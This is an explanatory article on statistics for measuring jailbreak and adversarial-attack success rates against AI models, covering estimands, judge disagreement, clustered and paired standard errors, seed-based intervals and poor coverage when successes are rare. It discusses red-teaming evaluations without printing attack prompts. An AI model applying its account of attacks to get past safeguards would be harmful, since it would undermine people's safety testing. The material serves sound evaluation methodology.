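# Confidence intervals for attack success rates and robustness estimates of machine learning models

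## What an attack success rate estimates

An attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to make it fail. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice; the altered image is called an adversarial example. A language model that normally refuses harmful requests may comply when a user disguises one, which is called a jailbreak. Researchers run many attacks, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share judged successful. Developers and academics use it to compare models or to check whether a new defence has helped.

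If 30 of the 150 prompts in a test end in a successful attack, the attack success rate is 30/150, or 20%. If the testers had picked another 150 prompts from the same source, they might have counted 26 successes, or 35, and reported 17% or 23% for the same attack on the same model. A confidence interval is the usual way to state how much variation to expect from the choice of prompts.

### How one outcome comes about

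Each of the 150 outcomes comes from four steps, any of which can involve chance. A tester picks a prompt, the attack turns it into the model's input, the model responds, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) labels the response a success or a failure.

Prompts differ in difficulty, so a batch that happens to contain many easy ones gives a high rate. Many attacks also make random choices. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit point out in *The Great Pretender* (2026) that rerunning an attack with a different random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, can produce different inputs and therefore a different rate.

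The model's answers also vary, because language models usually choose each word at random, favoring likelier words. A setting called temperature controls how strongly they favor them. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts, with no attack applied, to four models of modest size. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels on different runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the likeliest word, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label from seed to seed. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and partly to the judge.

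A judge that is a language model may label the same response differently on two occasions. Monteuuis and colleagues give a hypothetical case of ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three so borderline that the judge's label is effectively a coin toss. The attack success rate is 100% if the judge labels all three harmful and 70% if it labels all three safe. Each of these extremes would occur one time in eight, even with the same attack and responses. Two different judges can also disagree with each other, and Larsen's two judge models gave the same label 89% of the time. If one judge is consistently more lenient than the other, repeating the labelling will not average out the difference.

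### The rate in the sample and the rate behind it

The 20% is an estimate of the true rate, $p$, which is the share of successes the testers would find if they could run the whole procedure on every prompt in the population they care about. Nobody observes $p$. Statisticians call it the estimand, meaning the population quantity that an estimate is meant to measure. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, similarly treats test scores as evidence about the average over an unseen "question universe".

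Write $y_i = 1$ if prompt $i$ ends in a success and $y_i = 0$ if it does not. The true rate is the average of $y$ over the population. Putting sample values into the formula that defines an estimand gives a plug-in estimate, which in this case is the average over the sample:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i = \frac{30}{150} = 0.20.$$

If many teams repeated the study, each with its own 150 prompts, their estimates would vary around $p$. The standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates. For 150 independent outcomes and a rate near 20%, it is about 3.3 percentage points (the next section derives the formula). Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate gives an interval from 13.6% to 26.4%.

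The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the recipe's coverage, meaning the share of its intervals that would contain the true value over many repeated studies. If a hundred teams each drew their own prompts and followed the recipe, about 95 of their intervals would contain $p$. No team could tell from its own data whether its interval did.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true rate $p$ over many repeated tests, if the method's assumptions are correct. It is not the probability that $p$ lies between 13.6% and 26.4%, because a computed interval either contains $p$ or misses it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes this misreading to applying a probability that holds before the test, when the interval is still unknown,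 to the interval computed from the data. Confidence interval theory gives no probability that this particular interval contains $p$. Obtaining one requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test, and a Bayesian credible interval computed from it and the data.

Even under ideal conditions, a 95% confidence interval has an 83% chance of containing the estimate from a second study of the same size, according to Greenland and colleagues. Expecting 95% is a related mistake. The chance is lower because the second estimate has its own error, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either one.

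Training does little to prevent this misreading. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review a survey that gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, and one of its "false" items, that "we can be 95% confident" about the range, is close to the wording of many textbooks. The 2% may therefore understate how many people understand confidence intervals, but the basic misreading is certainly common.

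### Robust accuracy

Work on image classifiers more often reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. How this relates to the attack success rate depends on what goes in the denominator. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, count successes only among inputs that the classifier got right beforehand, so that the attack gets no credit for errors already there. Then

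$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

where clean accuracy is the share of inputs the classifier gets right with no attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack then spoils 270 of those. The attack success rate is 270/900, or 30%, and robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Somebody who divided by all 1,000 images would report an attack success rate of 27% for the same experiment. The 900 is also a result of the sample, so the rate is a ratio of two uncertain counts, and the delta method, which has its own section, deals with such ratios.

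*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy more strictly, as the share of test images for which no permitted change fools the classifier. Nobody can search every permitted change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which none succeeds. An attack that nobody has invented yet might succeed on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

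### Fixing the estimand first

An interval has to be an interval *for* something, and the 150 outcomes do not settle what that is.

Testers may want the success rate on the exact prompts they used, or on a wider population of similar prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for ordinary benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must also account for the random selection of questions. The choice between the two can change the conclusion of a comparison. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of language models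 may differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

Suppose the model and judge are so consistent that the attack always succeeds on 30 of the 150 prompts and never on the other 120. The success rate on these prompts is then exactly 20%, so its interval has zero width, while the interval for the wider population still runs from 13.6% to 26.4%. Now suppose the attack succeeds 40% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half. The average is again 20%, but some of the variation now comes from chance within each prompt, and the margin is about 5.5 points either way for these prompts and 6.4 for the population. Testers would have to repeat the attempts to tell the two cases apart, because a single attempt per prompt produces roughly 30 successes and 120 failures in both.

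The right estimand depends on the claim. A developer checking whether an update has fixed 150 known failures cares only about those 150. A claim about a model's safety in general needs a population of prompts. Greenland and colleagues count random selection among the assumptions behind all common intervals, but people write most prompt lists by hand. For a hand-written list, the wider interval describes a hypothetical population of similar prompts, and its usefulness depends on how plausible that population is.

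The estimand also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the tenth, so success within $k$ attempts is a different estimand for each $k$. A separate section covers this.

Then there is the choice between average and worst case. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of the 150 prompts. The average rate is 20%, and so is the rate of the better attack. But an attacker who can use both will succeed on anything from 20% of the prompts, if the same 30 are vulnerable to each, to 40%, if the two sets do not overlap. All of these figures could appear in a paper as "the" attack success rate. (Picking the strongest attack after seeing the results brings a bias of its own, which belongs with optimised attacks.)

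### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it is meaningful to compare two attack success rates. They imagine a team that tests a new jailbreak method and an older one on the same model and gets success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The new method certainly succeeded more often in this test. Claiming that it would also do better on prompts outside the test requires an inference from sample to population. Calling it the superior method further assumes that the true success rate is a good measure of superiority.

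Confidence intervals help with the inference. If each method had its own 20 prompts, the 25-point difference would have a margin of error of about 30 points, so chance alone could account for it. With 200 prompts each, the margin shrinks to about 9.5 points and chance becomes a poor explanation. A larger sample does not help with the last step. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the case to a medical trial with survival rates of 0.65 and 0.40. If one rate measured survival after two years and the other after three, the comparison would be invalid however many patients were enrolled.

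They propose defining the estimand as a probabilistic threat model. Its success criterion specifies which responses an ideal expert would judge undesirable for a given prompt. Its goal distribution specifies which harmful prompts are of interest and how often each occurs, for example among the harmful prompts that real users send to a deployed system. The model also states what the attacker knows, what resources are available, and what is off limits. Together with a rule for combining several attempts on one prompt, these components determine a single true rate $p$. In the actual test, the judge stands in for the ideal expert, and a finite list of prompts stands in for the distribution.

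Chouldechova and colleagues consider two attack success rates comparable if they meet two conditions. First, the estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare, a condition they call conceptual coherence. Second, each estimated rate must be a valid measurement of its own estimand.

Some published comparisons break the coherence condition. In one re-examined comparison, a new method scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each prompt for the new method and in effect counted a success if any of them passed, but they had judged only one response per prompt for the established method. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries. The gap may still reflect a better method, but we can't tell from these two scores.

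A tester who only wants to know whether a model *can* fail does not need a confidence interval, because one genuine successful attack proves that it can.

### Errors that no interval covers

Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the estimand that arises from random sampling, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A validity problem is a systematic difference between what the test measures and what the researcher claims to have measured. A larger sample does not reduce this difference, but it narrows the confidence interval, which makes the wrong number look more trustworthy.

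The definition of success can affect an attack success rate more than anything else in the test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran one class of attack on 50 requests against each of three models, 150 cases in all. A rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 144 out of 150 (96.0%). A language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was gave 4 out of 150 (2.7%). Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a 93-point difference. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone does not prove which judge is wrong, but when they read the 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only repeated the request in English without answering it. A later section shows how to correct for a judge whose error rate is known, but that correction cannot fix a poor definition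 of success.

Unrepresentative prompts also make an attack success rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts on political activities from a study that had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. Complying with one of the ten would clearly have violated OpenAI's own policy. Seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model breaks the policy.

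An attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tested. If its confidence interval is 13.6% to 26.4%, a stronger attack on the same prompts might still succeed 60% of the time. Likewise, testing more images under the same attack gives a more precise estimate of robust accuracy under that attack, but it doesn't show how accurate the model would be under a stronger one.

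## The central limit theorem interval, with independent and grouped data

The interval from 13.6% to 26.4% came from a standard error of 3.3 points, based on the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and a multiplier of 1.96, based on the central limit theorem. Both treat the 150 outcomes as independent. That is reasonable for 150 unrelated prompts with one attempt each, but many attack tests repeat the attempts on each prompt or use several versions of one request, which requires a different calculation.

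### From the theorem to the interval

Suppose that $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are independent draws from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$, and that $\bar{y}$ is their average. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of $\sqrt{n}(\bar{y}-\mu)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows. In a large sample, the average is therefore approximately normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, even if the individual outcomes are not. For example, a single attack outcome is 0 or 1, but if many teams ran the test, a histogram of their estimated rates would look roughly like a bell curve.

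Yes-or-no outcomes always have finite variance, so they meet that condition. They also share a single distribution if testers pick each prompt at random from the same population. Prompts differ in difficulty, but every pick has the same chance $p$ of ending in a success before the prompt is known. The main concern is independence, which fails when one outcome helps to predict another, as with two attempts on the same prompt. The theorem also describes a limit as $n$ grows, and the approximation can be poor when $n$ is small or successes are rare, which the next section covers.

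Because $y^2 = y$ when $y$ is 0 or 1, the mean of $y^2$ is also $p$, and the variance of one outcome is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Variances of independent outcomes add, so the number of successes has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $n$ to get a rate divides its variance by $n^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 150$, this gives the 3.3 points above.

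The formula contains the true rate, which nobody knows, so testers substitute $\hat{p}$. Slutsky's theorem justifies the substitution. If a random quantity $X_n$ approaches the distribution of $X$, and another quantity $Y_n$ converges to a nonzero constant $c$, then $X_n/Y_n$ approaches the distribution of $X/c$. Here $X_n$ is $\sqrt{n}(\hat{p}-p)$ and $Y_n$ is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, which converges to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It follows that

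$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}}$$

approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The course notes *Asymptotics & the Central Limit Theorem* use the term "approximate pivotal quantity" for a ratio like this, whose limiting distribution contains nothing unknown. In the example, the substitution matters little. If the true rate were 17% or 23% instead of 20%, the standard error would be 3.1 or 3.4 points instead of 3.3.

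A standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 95%. So in about 95% of repeated studies $z$ lies in that range, and rearranging the two inequalities to isolate $p$ gives the normal interval,

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

### How many prompts a test needs

The same formula works in reverse for planning. If a tester wants a margin of $E$ on either side and expects a rate near $p$, then

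$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

A margin of 3 percentage points at a rate of 10% requires $3.84 \times 0.09/0.0009$, or about 384 independent prompts. The table lists other cases.

| Expected rate | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 384 | 3,457 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 384 | 1,067 | 9,604 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. A tester who has no idea of the rate can assume 50% when planning, where $p(1-p)$ is largest, and the margin will be no wider than planned.

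Common prompt lists are smaller than most of these numbers. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. With one attempt per request and a rate of 10%, the margins would be 4.2 points for HarmBench and 5.9 for JailbreakBench. With a rate near 50%, they would be 6.9 and 9.8 points.

### More attempts on the same prompts

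A tester with only 100 prompts can reduce the uncertainty in the estimate by attacking each one ten times, but finding 900 more prompts would reduce it much more.

Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that an attempt on prompt $i$ succeeds. The variance of a single outcome then splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\pi_i(1-\pi_i)]}_{\text{chance within a prompt}}.$$

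Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's guide, applies this split to language model tests in general. With $n$ prompts and $m$ attempts on each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\pi_i(1-\pi_i)]}{m}\right).$$

Extra attempts at each prompt average out the chance within that prompt, but the error from happening to sample easy or hard prompts shrinks only as $n$ grows.

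Miller works through a case in which the probabilities $\pi_i$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Making two attempts per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of prompts with one attempt on each.

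Miller advises against getting around this by lowering the model's temperature, which makes its answers less random, unless the low temperature is itself the thing to study. Suppose that in the same example the model at temperature zero always does whatever it did more than half the time before. Attacks then always succeed on half the prompts and always fail on the rest. This removes the randomness within each prompt, but it triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the attempts no longer helps. In other cases the average success rate changes too, so the tester gets a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

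Some evidence suggests that temperature shifts variance in this way in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from chance at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. For attacks, Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. Two tests with the same average rate can therefore need different numbers of attempts per prompt.

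### Clustered standard errors

With 100 prompts and ten attempts on each, it is tempting to count 1,000 outcomes and put $n = 1{,}000$ into the simple formula. But the ten attempts on a prompt form a cluster, and their outcomes tend to agree. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly. It is the correlation between two attempts on the same prompt, and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

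$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)}{p(1-p)}.$$

If $\rho = 0$, all prompts are equally hard and the attempts are effectively independent. If $\rho = 1$, each prompt always succeeds or always fails, and nine of every ten attempts are wasted. Substituting $\rho$ into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. It is the variance with clustering divided by the variance that the same number of independent outcomes would give.

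Suppose the 1,000 attempts give a rate of 20% and $\rho$ is 0.5. The naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/1000}$, or 1.26 percentage points. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the correct standard error is $1.26 \times \sqrt{5.5}$, or 3.0 points. The correct 95% interval runs from 14.2% to 25.8%, while the naive interval runs from 17.5% to 22.5%. The 1,000 attempts give about the same precision as 182 independent ones. The next table shows the effect of adding attempts to the same 100 prompts.

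| Attempts per prompt | Naive standard error | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports three complete runs of one attack on the same requests and the same undefended model, each with a different random seed. The correlation between the outcomes of any two runs was between 0.56 and 0.66, averaging 0.62. Most of the disagreement came from the attack rather than the judging, since two sets of judgments on identical responses had a correlation of 0.93. Other attacks and models will have other values.

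Nobody needs to know $\rho$ to compute the standard error. Let $y_{ij}$ be the outcome of attempt $j$ on prompt $i$, and $N$ the total number of attempts. The clustered standard error is the square root of

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-\hat{p})\Bigr)^2,$$

a form that *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of models' abilities with long texts, uses for questions that share a source text. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring. If attempts on the same prompt mostly fall on the same side of the average, the deviations build up and the variance grows. If they are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the naive variance.

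When every prompt has the same number of attempts, the formula reduces to the standard deviation of the prompts' success shares divided by $\sqrt{n}$. In the example, the 100 shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.297, which again gives 3.0 points. The shortcut $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ is wrong for such data because the shares are fractions, which vary less than zeros and ones do. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the shortcut for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide. If the number of attempts differs between prompts, the pooled rate gives more weight to prompts with more attempts, so the tester should first decide whether to estimate an average over attempts or over prompts.

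Estimating $\rho$ is still useful for planning the next test. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates it for repeated runs of AI agents with a one-way analysis of variance. The variance of the prompts' shares overstates the true variance between prompts, because ten attempts on equally hard prompts would also give slightly different shares. The correction subtracts the average variance within prompts divided by $m$. In the example, the corrected variance between prompts is $0.088 - 0.08/10 = 0.08$, so $\rho$ is $0.08/(0.08+0.08) = 0.5$.

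Miller measured how much clustering matters on three standard benchmarks, using Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
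| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

With a ratio of 3.05, DROP's 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The squared ratio is the design effect, so the ratios imply rough $\rho$ values of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. These benchmarks measure correct answers rather than attack success, but they show that a tester cannot guess the correction from the number of questions per cluster alone.

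### Choosing the clusters

Attack tests often have more than one level of grouping. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, runs ten trials on each of 600 requests, which are variations on 60 original requests. Averaging each request's ten trials accounts for the repeated trials, but the ten variations on each original are still related, so the benchmark's intervals use the 60 originals as clusters. In general, it is enough to cluster at the highest level at which testers sampled at random, because the clusters then contain everything below that level, including repeated attempts.

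Similar outcomes do not always need to be clustered, however. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, who showed that the right clusters depend on how the sample was drawn and not on correlation alone. For example, attacks may succeed far more often on requests about fraud than on requests about weapons. These harm categories are still not clusters if the claim concerns a population with a fixed mix of categories and every possible sample would have that mix. If the testers instead picked five categories at random out of fifty and want to generalise to all fifty, they should treat the categories as clusters.

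Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows the difference on MATH-500, a set of math problems spanning 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals captured the true score only 58% of the time when each sample took its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations, compared with 99% when every sample had the same mix.

Qiu also measured the effect of having few clusters. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and recorded one model's score. With 100 templates and one problem from each, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten problems from each, it was 9.2 points. An interval that treated the 100 problems as independent was equally wide in both cases, and with ten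 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between problems from one template was about 0.74, so increasing the number of problems per template from five to ten would have lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, $\rho$ was about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects, instead of at random from the full set, still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

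Clustered standard errors are estimated from the variation between clusters, so with only ten clusters they tend to be too small. *GYROval* gives a rough minimum of 50 clusters, taken from the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller, and puts the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Qiu takes $\rho$ from earlier results or a pilot and multiplies the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is now the number of problems per template. For ten templates, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2, and the coverage of the intervals to at least 93%. The pilot needs several problems from each of at least 15 sources to be reliable. The correction worked less well for success within 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

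### Two models on the same prompts

Most tests compare two models, or one model before and after a change. If each model has its own independent sample of prompts, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. If both models get the same prompts, their outcomes are usually correlated, because a prompt that defeats one model is more likely to defeat the other. Taking the difference on each prompt removes the variation in prompt difficulty that the models share.

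Let $d_i = y_{A,i} - y_{B,i}$ for a test with one attempt per prompt. The difference is 1 if the attack succeeds only on model A, −1 if it succeeds only on model B, and 0 if the two outcomes agree. If $b$ prompts succeed only on A and $c$ only on B, the average difference is $\bar{d} = (b-c)/n$. Since $d_i^2$ is 1 for each of the $b + c$ prompts where the models disagree and 0 for the others, the variance of $d_i$ is $(b+c)/n - \bar{d}^2$, and

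$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{d}) = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n-\bar{d}^{\,2}}{n}}.$$

Suppose 200 prompts give attack success rates of 40% on model A and 30% on model B. The attack succeeds on both models for 50 prompts, on A alone for 30, on B alone for 10, and on neither for 110. The difference is 20/200, or 10 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.20-0.01)/200}$, or 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 16 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.24+0.21)/200}$, or 4.7 points, and an interval from 0.7 to 19.3 points.

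Both intervals exclude zero here, but with a smaller difference, the unpaired interval could include zero while the paired one does not. If 24 prompts had succeeded on A alone instead of 30, the difference would be 7 points, with a paired interval from 1.4 to 12.6 and an unpaired interval from −2.2 to 16.2.

The gain from pairing depends on the correlation between the two models' outcomes, which is 0.58 in the example. On popular benchmarks, Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models. Pairing requires no extra testing, as long as the testers keep the outcome of every prompt and not just the totals. A defence that blocks some requests but makes others more likely to succeed could make the correlation low or even negative, and the paired standard error would then correctly be larger. With several attempts per prompt, the same method works on the differences between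 the two models' success shares on each prompt. If the prompts are related, the standard error also needs to account for clustering in these differences.

Repeating attempts helps a comparison more than it helps a single rate. Pairing removes much of the variation between prompts, so more of what remains is chance variation between attempts at the same prompt, which averaging reduces. Wang measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that chance variation was usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the difference between a typical pair of models near 50% accuracy had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both. As a rule of thumb for tests with one attempt per question, Wang suggests that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one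 model's score. In the example of 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.1 points for the paired difference and 3.5 points for one model's score. All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, and the share of variation due to chance may differ for attacks.

Planning a comparison also requires a choice of power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula for the number of independent prompts is

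$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With a variance of 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, the answer is 969 prompts. That variance assumes no chance within prompts at all, so a jailbreak test with one attempt per prompt will often need more. With the variance of 0.19 from the example above, it would take about 1,650. Miller also calculates what repetition can do for a test of fixed size. With 198 questions and plausible variances, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

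A table of many models contains many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such analyses, reports a reanalysis of a public ranking in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Intervals over random seeds

Many papers on attacks compute their intervals differently. The researchers run the whole test several times on the same prompts, changing only the random seed, and build an interval from the spread of the resulting rates. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with ten seeds. If the ten rates have mean $\bar{p}$ and standard deviation $s$, the interval is

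$$\bar{p} \pm 2.26\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

The multiplier is 2.26 rather than 1.96 because ten values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Student's t distribution, here with nine degrees of freedom, accounts for that extra uncertainty.

One attack on one version of the Tulu 3 model had an average success rate of 0.31 ± 0.01 on the 200 HarmBench requests. The interval describes how much that average would vary across reruns on the same requests with new seeds. It includes the randomness within each prompt but not the variation between prompts, which is right for a claim about these requests alone.

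The interval is far too narrow for a wider population of requests. A margin of 1 point over ten seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs. If the randomness is independent across requests, this implies a variance of about 0.04 per outcome, out of a total of $0.31 \times 0.69 = 0.21$. The remaining 0.17 is variance between requests, which adds a margin of about 6 points. Ehghaghi and colleagues also mention resampling the requests, but a margin of 1 point is too small to include the variation between them.

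Another of their results shows how much the choice of requests can matter. An attack developed on one model and used against another, Qwen3-8B, succeeded at a rate of 0.15 ± 0.02 on HarmBench and 0.06 ± 0.01 on JailbreakBench. Sampling variation between requests would give the 9-point gap a margin of up to about 7 points, so it probably does not explain the whole gap. The two lists seem to represent populations of different difficulty, and an interval for one population does not apply to the other, even if it allows for the sampling of requests.

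Computing the variance question by question measures the chance within prompts more precisely than using the overall scores. Wang tests both methods on simulated data with 100 questions and five runs. The first computes the variance of the five outcomes on each question, averages these variances over the questions, and divides by 100. The second takes the variance of the five overall scores. Both estimate the same quantity, but the estimates from the overall scores had a variance about 500 times as large. The question-by-question method requires outcomes on different questions to vary independently within a run. It would fail for an attack that searches for one piece of text and adds it to every prompt, because a lucky search raises the success rate on all prompts in that run.

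In such a test, results vary with both the runs and the prompts, so the interval has to account for both. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), each run of a randomised search produced one best attack, which the researchers then tried on 60 new items per task. They computed their intervals with a bootstrap, resampling the runs and the items together 10,000 times and keeping each item paired across the conditions they compared.

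## How sample size and rare successes affect the interval

The normal interval is an approximation that improves as the number of prompts grows, but it can still be poor in a large test. If a model resists nearly every attack, thousands of prompts may produce only a handful of successes, and a 95% interval can then miss the true rate much more than 5% of the time.

### Exact coverage at a true rate of 2%

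For independent prompts, nobody has to guess how often the interval fails. With $n$ prompts and a true rate $p$, the number of successes $x$ follows a binomial distribution, and each possible $x$ leads to one interval, from $L(x)$ to $U(x)$. The coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain $p$:

$$C(p,n)=\sum_{x:\,L(x)\le p\le U(x)}\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts and the true rate is 2%, so that two successes are expected.

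| Successes | Probability | Normal interval | Contains 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 0% to 0% | No |
| 1 | 27.1% | −1.0% to 3.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 27.3% | −0.7% to 4.7% | Yes |
| 3 | 18.2% | −0.3% to 6.3% | Yes |
| 4 to 7 | 14.0% | Lower end between 0.2% and just under 2% | Yes |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | Lower end above 2% | No |

The coverage is 86.6%, so a nominal 95% interval misses about one time in seven. Almost all of the misses come from tests with no successes, where $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. The interval lies below the true rate 13.3% of the time and above it 0.1% of the time, whereas a 95% interval should miss about equally often on each side. In a safety test, an interval that is too low makes the model look more resistant than it is.

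The table also contains negative attack success rates. The lower end of the normal interval falls below zero when $\hat{p} < 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, which simplifies to

$$\hat{p} < \frac{3.84}{n+3.84}.$$

In a test with at least 14 prompts, the lower end of the 95% Wald interval falls below zero only when there are one, two or three successes. Cutting the interval off at zero makes it look better but doesn't change its coverage, because no true rate is negative. By symmetry, the upper end exceeds 100% when there are one, two or three failures.

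### Why the expected counts matter

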